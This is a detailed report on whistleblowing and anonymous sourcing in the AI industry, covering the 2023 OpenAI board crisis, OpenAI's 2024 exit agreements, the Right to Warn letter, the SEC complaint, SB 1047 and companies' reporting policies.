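An employee who still wants to tell the public will usually talk to a reporter, and the two have to agree on terms. "On the record" means the reporter may quote her by name. "On background" usually means the reporter may publish what she says but identify her only by a loose description, such as "a person familiar with the matter". "Off the record" means the reporter may not publish what she says, although he may try to get the same information from someone else. Reporters don't all use these terms in the same way, so a careful source settles their meaning before she says anything. Most newsrooms do not consider themselves bound by a request for anonymity made after the interview.

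Reporters cannot promise anonymity to every source. The Associated Press, whose rules are fairly typical, permits it only if the source is reliable and in a position to know, and only for important information, not opinion, that the source will not give otherwise. A manager must approve the material and know who the source is. The reporter should also explain in the story why the source wanted anonymity.

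Editors generally want a second source or a document as well. How much a second source adds depends on where that person got the information. Suppose each of two people is wrong about a fact one time in five. If they learned it separately, both will be wrong only one time in 25. If both heard it from the same colleague, the chance is still about one in five. Readers of a story that cites "two people" can't tell which case it is. A document is better evidence that someone wrote something, but it may not be evidence that what they wrote is true.

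### What shield laws protect

A shield law limits courts' power to make reporters reveal their sources. California's, which is part of the state constitution, prevents judges from holding reporters in contempt for refusing to name a source or hand over unpublished material. In 2004, Apple tried to find out who had given details of an unreleased product to several websites. In 2006, a California appeals court ruled in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* that the shield law covered the people who ran the sites, and that Apple could not get their messages from their email provider instead.

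A criminal defendant's right to a fair trial can override the protection, and a reporter who is personally sued may face penalties other than contempt. There is no federal shield statute, and in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) the Supreme Court refused to excuse reporters from testifying before grand juries. A safety organisation such as METR would also have trouble qualifying as press.

More importantly for employees, the shield belongs to the reporter and does not stop a company from searching its own servers, questioning its staff or firing the person it suspects. A source has some recourse if the newspaper reveals her identity. In 1982, Dan Cohen, a political consultant in Minnesota, gave two newspapers damaging records about a candidate after their reporters promised him anonymity. Their editors overruled the reporters and named him, and his employer fired him the same day. The Supreme Court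 held in 1991 that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing over the broken promise, and he eventually won $200,000.

### How companies identify sources

Most leak investigations begin with a list of people who could have known the information. Access logs record who opened, printed or downloaded a file, and investigators compare that list with who has contacted the outlet. A well-documented example from outside the AI industry is the case of Reality Winner, a US intelligence contractor. After The Intercept obtained a classified report in 2017, investigators found that six people had printed it and that, of those six, only Winner had emailed the outlet from her work computer.

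A company can shorten the list of possible sources by telling fewer people about a project. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had begun restricting sensitive projects to small groups, whose members had to check that a colleague belonged to the group before discussing the work in shared offices. This protects secrets from spies and competitors, but also makes a member who talks to a reporter easier to identify. Some organisations also give each recipient a slightly different version of a document, so that a quotation can be traced to one person's copy.

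Investigators may also examine devices. An employer can generally search a laptop or phone that it owns, and company software on a personal phone may reveal more than the owner realises. This is why *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, a 2026 news story, includes a request that insiders contact its reporters from a non-work device on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Phone inspections later became part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026.

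AI companies have acted on such investigations several times. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes. Meta confirmed in February 2025 that it had fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. A year later The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI's security staff were entering news articles into a special version of ChatGPT that could search internal documents, Slack messages and email. The tool then suggested which files or channels contained the published details and who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI caught anyone this way. The tool is faster than the older method of listing who had access, but access to a file still does not prove that someone leaked it.

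### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the board's six members voted to remove him: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back.

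The directors explained almost nothing, so anonymous sources supplied most of what the public learned that week. Much better evidence came out later through a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing AI company. Lawyers questioned the main participants under oath in 2025, and a jury heard the case in spring 2026.

Sutskever's sworn account is the most detailed. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025), he had thought for at least a year that Altman should go, but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The outside directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman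 would make the discussions "disappear". He was a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, and he also had a large financial stake in the company. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, found a text message from that week that valued his vested shares at about $4 billion.

### Claims that later evidence confirmed

Several anonymously sourced reports about events were right. On the first weekend, The Verge reported that the board was discussing Altman's return (Fortune, 2023). *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes messages in which Altman asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". The Information reported that the board had approached Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger. Sutskever confirmed under oath that the two sides had discussed one and said he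 had been very unhappy about it.

In March 2024 the *New York Times* reported from unnamed sources that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had sent Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had taken her concerns to the board. Murati disputed the report under her own name. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), she said that the sources were former directors trying to make her a scapegoat, that she had only given the board feedback it asked for, and that she had fought Altman's dismissal "aggressively".

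The trial supported the anonymous account on the facts. Lawyers produced a list of complaints that Murati had written in September 2022, and Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her. Toner testified that the two executives' concerns had significantly strengthened the board's own. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things. None of this proves that she wanted him dismissed. She called her concerns "completely management related", and her signature came first on the employees' letter demanding his return. But in 2024, the unnamed sources gave readers a more complete picture than her public statement alone did.

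In the same article, the *Times* reported that some directors objected to Altman's control of the OpenAI startup fund, which invested in other companies. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary. Toner later testified that the board had been concerned to learn that Altman owned the fund and had not told them.

*Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey also drew on insiders for a 2025 book. According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman had told directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's statement about the approvals was one reason for the firing. The testimony confirms what the directors believed, but Altman disputes their view of him. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported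 that he told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

### Claims that later evidence contradicted

The most famous anonymous claim appeared in Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), which cited two people who said several researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was connected with Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a project whose model could solve some math problems at the level of a schoolchild. The sources called the letter a key development before the firing and one of a longer list of grievances.

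Reuters disclosed that it had not seen the letter, that the researchers who wrote it had not responded, and that it could not verify what Q* could do. One source claimed that OpenAI had acknowledged the letter in a message to staff. An OpenAI spokesperson said the message had only alerted staff to news stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

Within days, other unnamed people contradicted the story. A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had nothing to do with the firing. In The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the board's thinking agreed and added that it was unclear whether anyone had written one. Readers then had anonymous sources on both sides and no good way to tell which were right.

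Later evidence strongly favours the denials that the letter helped cause the firing. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the decision resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the full review, and the people who commissioned it had an interest in calming things down. But the directors who fired Altman described much the same cause. Toner spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

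McCauley's testimony, which Heath quotes, contains the nearest thing to a list. She agreed with a lawyer that these matters had contributed:

- Altman's slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board
- what he said about the three GPT-4 approvals
- his failure to tell directors that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead in India without a safety review
- his failure to tell them about ChatGPT before its release
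- a false claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board
- a false claim that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review

The list doesn't include a letter, although the lawyer who wrote the questions might have left something out. Three of the six matters involve safety reviews, which seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding. The two are consistent if the directors objected to what Altman told them, or didn't tell them, about the reviews, rather than to a danger they saw in the products.

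Hagey also made a smaller error in a *Wall Street Journal* article, where she wrote that Sutskever expected employees to cheer when Altman left. Sutskever, who had not spoken to her for the article, testified that he had not expected cheers, only that staff wouldn't "feel strongly either way". She correctly reported that he had been waiting for the board to change, which other people could have seen or heard about, but his expectations about the staff were private.

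### Claims that remain unresolved

Nobody has established whether the Q* letter existed. Researchers might have written a letter that never reached the directors, or sent them a milder message that somebody later exaggerated. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" in an interview that month, so the Q* project itself almost certainly existed.

It is also unclear who started the merger talks. Sutskever said he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Accounts also differ on what Anthropic's future founders demanded at OpenAI. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a *New York Times* report in which three unnamed people said the future founders had first asked the board to remove Altman. Sutskever's memo describes a different demand, that Dario Amodei run all research and that OpenAI fire its president,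 Greg Brockman. The founders could have made both demands, or people could have confused one with the other.

Some of the sworn evidence is second-hand. Sutskever wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with another executive, and he never checked it. Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator, said in 2024 that he had only asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. The memo also accuses Altman of "subtle retaliation" against Murati for her feedback. Sutskever did not speak to Diane Yoon, the colleague who had attended the relevant meetings. Asked about relying on others, he said second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". No such investigation took place before the board voted, and WilmerHale also found that the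 board had acted without a full inquiry.

The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 after two hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits of the claims. The verdict therefore does not decide whether Altman misled the directors.

### The case against anonymous sources, and a reply

Nearly everyone who could have spoken about the crisis wanted something from it. Former directors wanted to look responsible, and investors wanted Altman back. Forbes reported from unnamed sources that investors planned to threaten lawsuits and cut off OpenAI's computing power. That story could have put pressure on the board even if the investors never carried out the plan. Murati complained that the *Times*'s sources were using the paper to protect themselves. When a source with that motive is named, readers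 can at least take the motive into account.

An anonymous source can also give a false impression without lying, for example by handing over only ten real screenshots from a thousand. The people in the other 990 may be unable to respond without breaking confidentiality themselves. If the story turns out to be wrong, the source usually faces no public consequences.

Errors grow as other outlets repeat them. Reuters had reported the letter as one of several factors in Altman's firing. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*, while covering the denial, said the board had reportedly fired Altman to stop him from releasing a model that threatened humanity, a claim neither of Reuters' sources had made.

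Without anonymous sources, the public would not have had careful, named accounts to rely on in November 2023. The board's statement was vague, and the chief operating officer's memo to staff mostly ruled out reasons for the firing. People who knew more had reasons to keep quiet. Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic, according to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. The public could not read Sutskever's deposition until November 2025, or parts of the others until January 2026, and then only because Musk, a very rich competitor, had sued. Without his lawsuit, the disputed reports about Murati's role might still be the best available.

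On balance, the anonymous reporting did more good than harm, if readers treated it with care. It was mostly right about meetings, talks and documents, which several people could have seen or heard. It was much less reliable about why people acted, and those claims spread furthest. This was only one crisis, and it was unusually easy to check. Most warnings about an AI model never lead to a trial, and a reporter who hears a warning from two frightened employees may have no memo to ask for. Even Reuters' sources, whose story was about a danger to humanity, did not say what the researchers thought the danger was.

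## 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In spring 2024 several safety researchers left OpenAI, and most of them said almost nothing about why. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led its team on controlling AI systems smarter than humans, resigned in the same week of May. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build such systems safely. Leike wrote only "I resigned." A few days later he added that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", CNBC (2024) reported.

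Piper (2024) explained former employees' silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published by the news site Vox on 17 May. The article reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract that barred them for life from criticising the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned.

### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which it called units, and these often made up most of what an employee expected to earn. Employees at technology companies usually think of vested equity as their own, like salary that has reached their bank account. (The sums have grown since. Quartz put OpenAI's stock-based pay at $1.5 million per employee in 2025.)

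A second Vox article, published on 22 May, used hundreds of pages of leaked documents to show how OpenAI got departing employees to sign. Employees who resigned received a general release, a contract in which they gave up legal claims against the company. It included a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, and telling anyone that the agreement existed would break it. A covering letter warned that anyone with vested units had to sign within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

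In two cases the documents expired after seven days. An OpenAI representative refused one employee's request for another week to read them. The company told another employee, who had asked for two weeks, that not signing could affect their equity and that it was "just doing things by the book". California's Silenced No More Act requires at least five business days for consulting a lawyer, which a week normally includes, so the deadline itself may have been lawful. But a week is not long to find a lawyer and get advice on a decision worth millions.

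Companies often give departing employees severance pay in exchange for their silence, but OpenAI offered people only the equity they already had. A contract normally requires each side to give the other something, and letting people keep their own property may not count, so a court might well have refused to enforce the agreement. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual". OpenAI could have answered that employees' ownership of the units had always been conditional, because the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled the equity already contained the 60-day rule.

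Those papers also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero, and gave it complete discretion over who could sell. The second power was probably more useful, because employees of a private company can't sell their equity on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, a sale arranged by the company. When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he would be ineligible for future tender offers. If it had carried out that threat, he might never have been able to sell his units, but OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had taken nothing from him.

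Doubts about whether the agreement was enforceable would have reassured few people. Suppose a departing researcher has $2 million in vested units and thinks there is only a 10% chance that OpenAI would succeed in cancelling them. Refusing to sign then has an expected cost of $200,000, and in return she gets the freedom to criticise the company, which she may not plan to do. Jacob Hilton, who left about a year before the terms became public, wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", according to The Decoder.

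### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in spring 2024 and did not sign the exit agreement. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". OpenAI describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems generally smarter than humans. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million. By his rough estimate, it was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

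He wrote at the time that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, but wasn't sure yet what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so refusing the exit terms, which cost him $2 million in equity, left him free only to give opinions, discuss what was already public, and reveal that OpenAI had tried to impose the terms. He confirmed publicly that he had given up his equity to avoid signing.

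### What Altman said and what the documents show

OpenAI told Piper after publication that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company thought this was a new policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Sam Altman acknowledged on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never used it and that he was embarrassed, adding, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

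Vox's documents make it harder to accept that Altman didn't know about the clauses. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day warning, and Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023. Chief executives sign many long documents without reading every clause, so Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew about these. But OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge.

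Employees questioned Altman and other executives about the contract at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later said in a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and no court has ruled on the accusation. The signatures show that Altman could have known, and Markov's declaration is some evidence that he did, but neither is conclusive.

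### What OpenAI released people from

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Kokotajlo therefore still had the equity he thought he had given up. The company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported.

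| Restriction | OpenAI's position after 23 May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Lifelong ban on criticism | Lifted, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee |
| Ban on recruiting OpenAI's staff or customers | Not enforced |
| Cancelling vested units | Promised never to do it |
| Exclusion from tender offers | Said former staff had always been able to sell at the same price and it expected no change |
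| Ban on mentioning the agreement | Depended on the wording of each person's email |
| Ban on revealing confidential information | Unchanged |

In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, a former employee who had left before 2019 wrote that he wanted to say publicly that he had received the release email. He realized, however, that the ban on mentioning the agreement might still bar him from admitting there had been anything to release him from. He asked the personnel department for permission, and it agreed. Another former employee pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, which left the legal force of an email unclear.

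The post was an attempt to find out who was still under the restriction. It borrowed the idea of a warrant canary. A company with a warrant canary states on its website that it has never received a secret government demand for data, and removes the statement if it receives one. Similarly, if enough former employees announced that they were free to speak, the silence of the others would suggest that they were still restricted. The post raised particular concern about at least 12 people who had moved into AI policy and six who worked on safety evaluations, since they might have to judge OpenAI in their new jobs. One reply was that people in such jobs usually have their own reasons not to criticise a company in public.

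Piper joined the same discussion and said she was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand told her they had been released, and many others confirmed it later. As far as she knew, everyone who had signed after 2019 had received an email, except those with mutual agreements, such as Sutskever and probably Anthropic's founders. People who had signed earlier sometimes had to ask to be released. Her sample was not random, but anyone still under the ban could have contacted her anonymously, and OpenAI would have gained little by secretly breaking a promise it had just made to the press.

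One of the former employees, who had since worked with METR, wrote that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. She thought other things did more to stop researchers from criticising AI companies: confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over people who need their cooperation, and a wish to be seen as neutral experts. Confidentiality agreements are the most important of these, because a non-disparagement agreement matters only for criticism that they don't already forbid. After the release in May 2024, a former OpenAI researcher could say that the company was careless, but if she had learned this from an internal test report, she still couldn't describe the report.

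### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (2024) reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers that April: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. The article cited one unnamed person for the firings and did not establish what either researcher had leaked.

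Aschenbrenner gave his side in a June podcast interview, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarised. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Colleagues and some leaders mostly called it helpful. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He says management was very unhappy about this and HR gave him an official warning.

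Some months later the company accused him of leaking. He had sent a document about safety and security measures to researchers outside OpenAI for feedback. He says this was normal practice and that he had removed anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI reportedly pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He considered that already public because the company had announced a similar timetable for its safety research. A lawyer also asked him about his views on AI and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023.

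Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him that it was firing him because of the earlier memo, and that the leak alone would have led to a warning. NDTV reported that an OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying the concerns he raised internally and with the board were not the reason he was fired. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8* (2024) that the story looked bad for OpenAI if it was true and complete, but that readers had heard only one side.

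OpenAI's records of the earlier warning and of the dismissal would probably settle whether the memo counted against him. The document he shared would show how sensitive its contents were, and the company's treatment of others who sent drafts to outsiders would show whether it applied its rule evenly. None of this is public. His account is detailed, and he has repeated a specific statement that he says the company made to him, which is stronger evidence than a guess about its motives. But he also has the most to gain from his account.

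The law might not have helped him even if he could prove everything he said. The contributing-factor test would favour him, since the memo would have made the difference between a warning and a dismissal. But section 1102.5 would not have covered the memo unless he had good reason to suspect a violation of the law, and poor security at a private company is often legal.

Two months after his dismissal, he published a long essay on the future of AI that spread widely. He then set up a hedge fund based on the essay's predictions, and the fund was managing about $1.5 billion when Fortune (2025) profiled it. Few people who lose their jobs in this way could expect a similar outcome.

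### A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence

On 4 June 2024, the same day as Aschenbrenner's interview, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that companies know a great deal about the dangers of their models and have little obligation to share it. As long as governments do not supervise these companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, yet confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company that may be causing the problem. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

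1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let employees speak about risks to the public as well as to those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
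4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle. The word "verifiably" makes the second demanding, because it means an employee should not have to trust the company's promise not to try to identify her. The fourth is the most radical, and the signatories limited it. They accepted that people should not reveal more than necessary, and that employees should first try a proper anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they said, employees should remain free to go to the public.

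Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. Nanda was the only named signatory still employed at either company, and he said he had no specific complaint about his employer. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

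The pattern of names fits the signatories' claim that people feared retaliation, but it is weak proof, since people may withhold their names simply to avoid publicity or awkwardness with colleagues. Anonymity also weakened the letter, because readers could not tell whether the four had seen something alarming at work or shared a general worry that many outsiders have.

Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, made a related complaint in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, that the group called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. The obvious explanation is that the details were confidential, which was the problem the letter raised, but the public still can't check a serious accusation.

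In July, the *Washington Post* quoted unnamed employees who said OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o, its newest model, to meet its own launch date. One said the company had "squeezed" them. OpenAI answered that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners on safety.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, criticized the fourth principle, arguing that it would allow safety staff to reveal confidential information whenever they thought it right, and that even a well-meant disclosure from an AI laboratory could be dangerous. His objection is strong if an employee alone decides when the other processes have "failed", and the letter doesn't say who else should. An employee might publish details of a security flaw and so let someone steal the model she was worried about. But if the company decides, it can keep a process open indefinitely so that it never counts as having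 failed. A regulator or an independent body with access to confidential material would avoid both problems, which may be why the signatories included them in the second principle. No such body had power over AI companies in 2024, so the principle that depended on it was the hardest to apply.

In response to the letter, OpenAI said that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was important, and already had an anonymous hotline. It also pointed to the Safety and Security Committee it had announced the week before. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for ‘right to warn’*, the committee included many members of OpenAI's board. Neither the hotline nor the committee was independent of OpenAI in the way the signatories had asked for. The company published a fuller policy on reporting concerns later that year.

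### The complaint to the SEC

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, to act on a formal complaint about OpenAI's contracts, including its exit agreements. The SEC had the power to fine the company. ABC News covered the letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* after the *Washington Post* obtained it.

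The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company's wording can break the rule even if it stops no one from reporting. In 2015 the engineering firm KBR paid $130,000 in the first case of this kind because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the matter without its lawyers' approval, although the SEC knew of no one whom the warning had stopped. The rule also applies to private companies, as Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) noted, so it was one of the few existing protections that certainly covered OpenAI.

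According to the July letter, OpenAI's non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, and employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The letter also said that employees had to keep the agreements secret and give up the financial awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one and make it tell past and present employees about their rights. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, called the contracts illegal, but the SEC had made no such finding.

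Senator Charles Grassley, who had campaigned against restrictive secrecy agreements for more than a decade, took up the complaint. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August asking for copies of the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations of OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. Requiring such permission may itself break the rule, even if the employer always grants it.

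Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, answered that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and updated its documents. She said its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). NDTV (2024) reported that Kwon had just given five other senators a similar written assurance, again with an exception for mutual agreements. These answers dealt with OpenAI's future conduct and did not show that the old agreements had been lawful. A company can still owe a penalty for having used a contract that it later corrects.

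The SEC has apparently never announced a case against OpenAI over the agreements. It usually does not disclose whether it has opened or closed an investigation, so it may have found no violation, decided the May 2024 changes were enough, or never looked closely. It still enforces the rule, and in May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over exit agreements that let former staff help the SEC but made them give up any award for doing so. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes the case. The fourth fault alleged in the complaint against OpenAI concerned the same kind of term.

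Even a successful complaint would have helped AI safety researchers only a little, because the rule protects only conversations with the SEC about securities law.

### Testimony in the Senate

On 17 September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard from four former AI company insiders: Saunders; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

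Saunders gave details that the June letter lacked. He testified that for long periods while he was at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have allowed him and hundreds of other engineers to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This gives Aschenbrenner's memo some support, since a second former employee had now publicly described poor security at OpenAI. But Saunders described a risk of theft rather than an actual theft, and his testimony is not evidence about why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner.

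Saunders said he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI. He asked Congress to protect employees who report dangers and to give them someone in government to contact. Toner also recommended stronger whistleblower protections, along with measures such as outside audits and rules requiring companies to disclose more about their models. She, too, said existing protections left a gap for people who report dangers that break no law. Senators of both parties were sympathetic, but Congress did not pass new protections that year.

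### SB 1047

California came closer in August, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

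The bill's whistleblower provisions addressed the gap that the June letter had described. They would have barred developers from stopping or punishing employees who told the state attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Employees would have needed only reasonable cause to believe this, and the protection would have applied even if the company was obeying the law. It would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing such risks. Developers would have had to set up an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to the person who had raised the concern.

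The bill would have protected an engineer who warned the attorney general that next year's model could break into other companies' computers, even if nothing had happened yet, as long as the harm she feared was large enough. This would have been a real change from section 1102.5. The bill would not have protected her if she had gone to a reporter or an outside group such as METR, and in this respect it was narrower than what the 13 signatories wanted.

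OpenAI opposed the bill. Kwon argued in a letter to Wiener that the federal government should regulate the most serious AI risks, and that a state law could slow innovation and drive companies out of California. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied in their own letter that OpenAI's opposition did not surprise them, and that they had left the company because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill.

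Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models caused similar harm. His veto message did not criticise the whistleblower provisions, but a governor of California cannot sign part of an ordinary bill and veto the rest, so the veto blocked them too. Wiener put a revised version in SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

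## 2024 to 2026: company reporting procedures and independent support groups

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an engineer worried about a dangerous but lawful model still had no statute to protect her and had to rely largely on her employer's own rules. In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its rules for raising concerns. In the three-page document, OpenAI (2024) asked staff to report suspected misconduct and promised not to retaliate. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggested this may have been partly public relations, since the document came after the row over the exit agreements and gave few specific guarantees.

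In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company insiders, began a campaign to get other companies to publish their reporting policies. The campaign page, *AI Companies*, sorts companies by openness. At level 0 a company discloses only that it has a policy, and at level 1 it publishes the whole policy. At level 2 it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received and how many of the people who made them have since left. AIWI argues that a reporting policy contains no trade secrets, and that large firms such as ASML and Heineken already publish theirs. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics about their cases.

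Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral were still below level 1, and no AI company had reached level 2. Anthropic promised internal and external reviews of how well it follows the policy.

### What the policies offer

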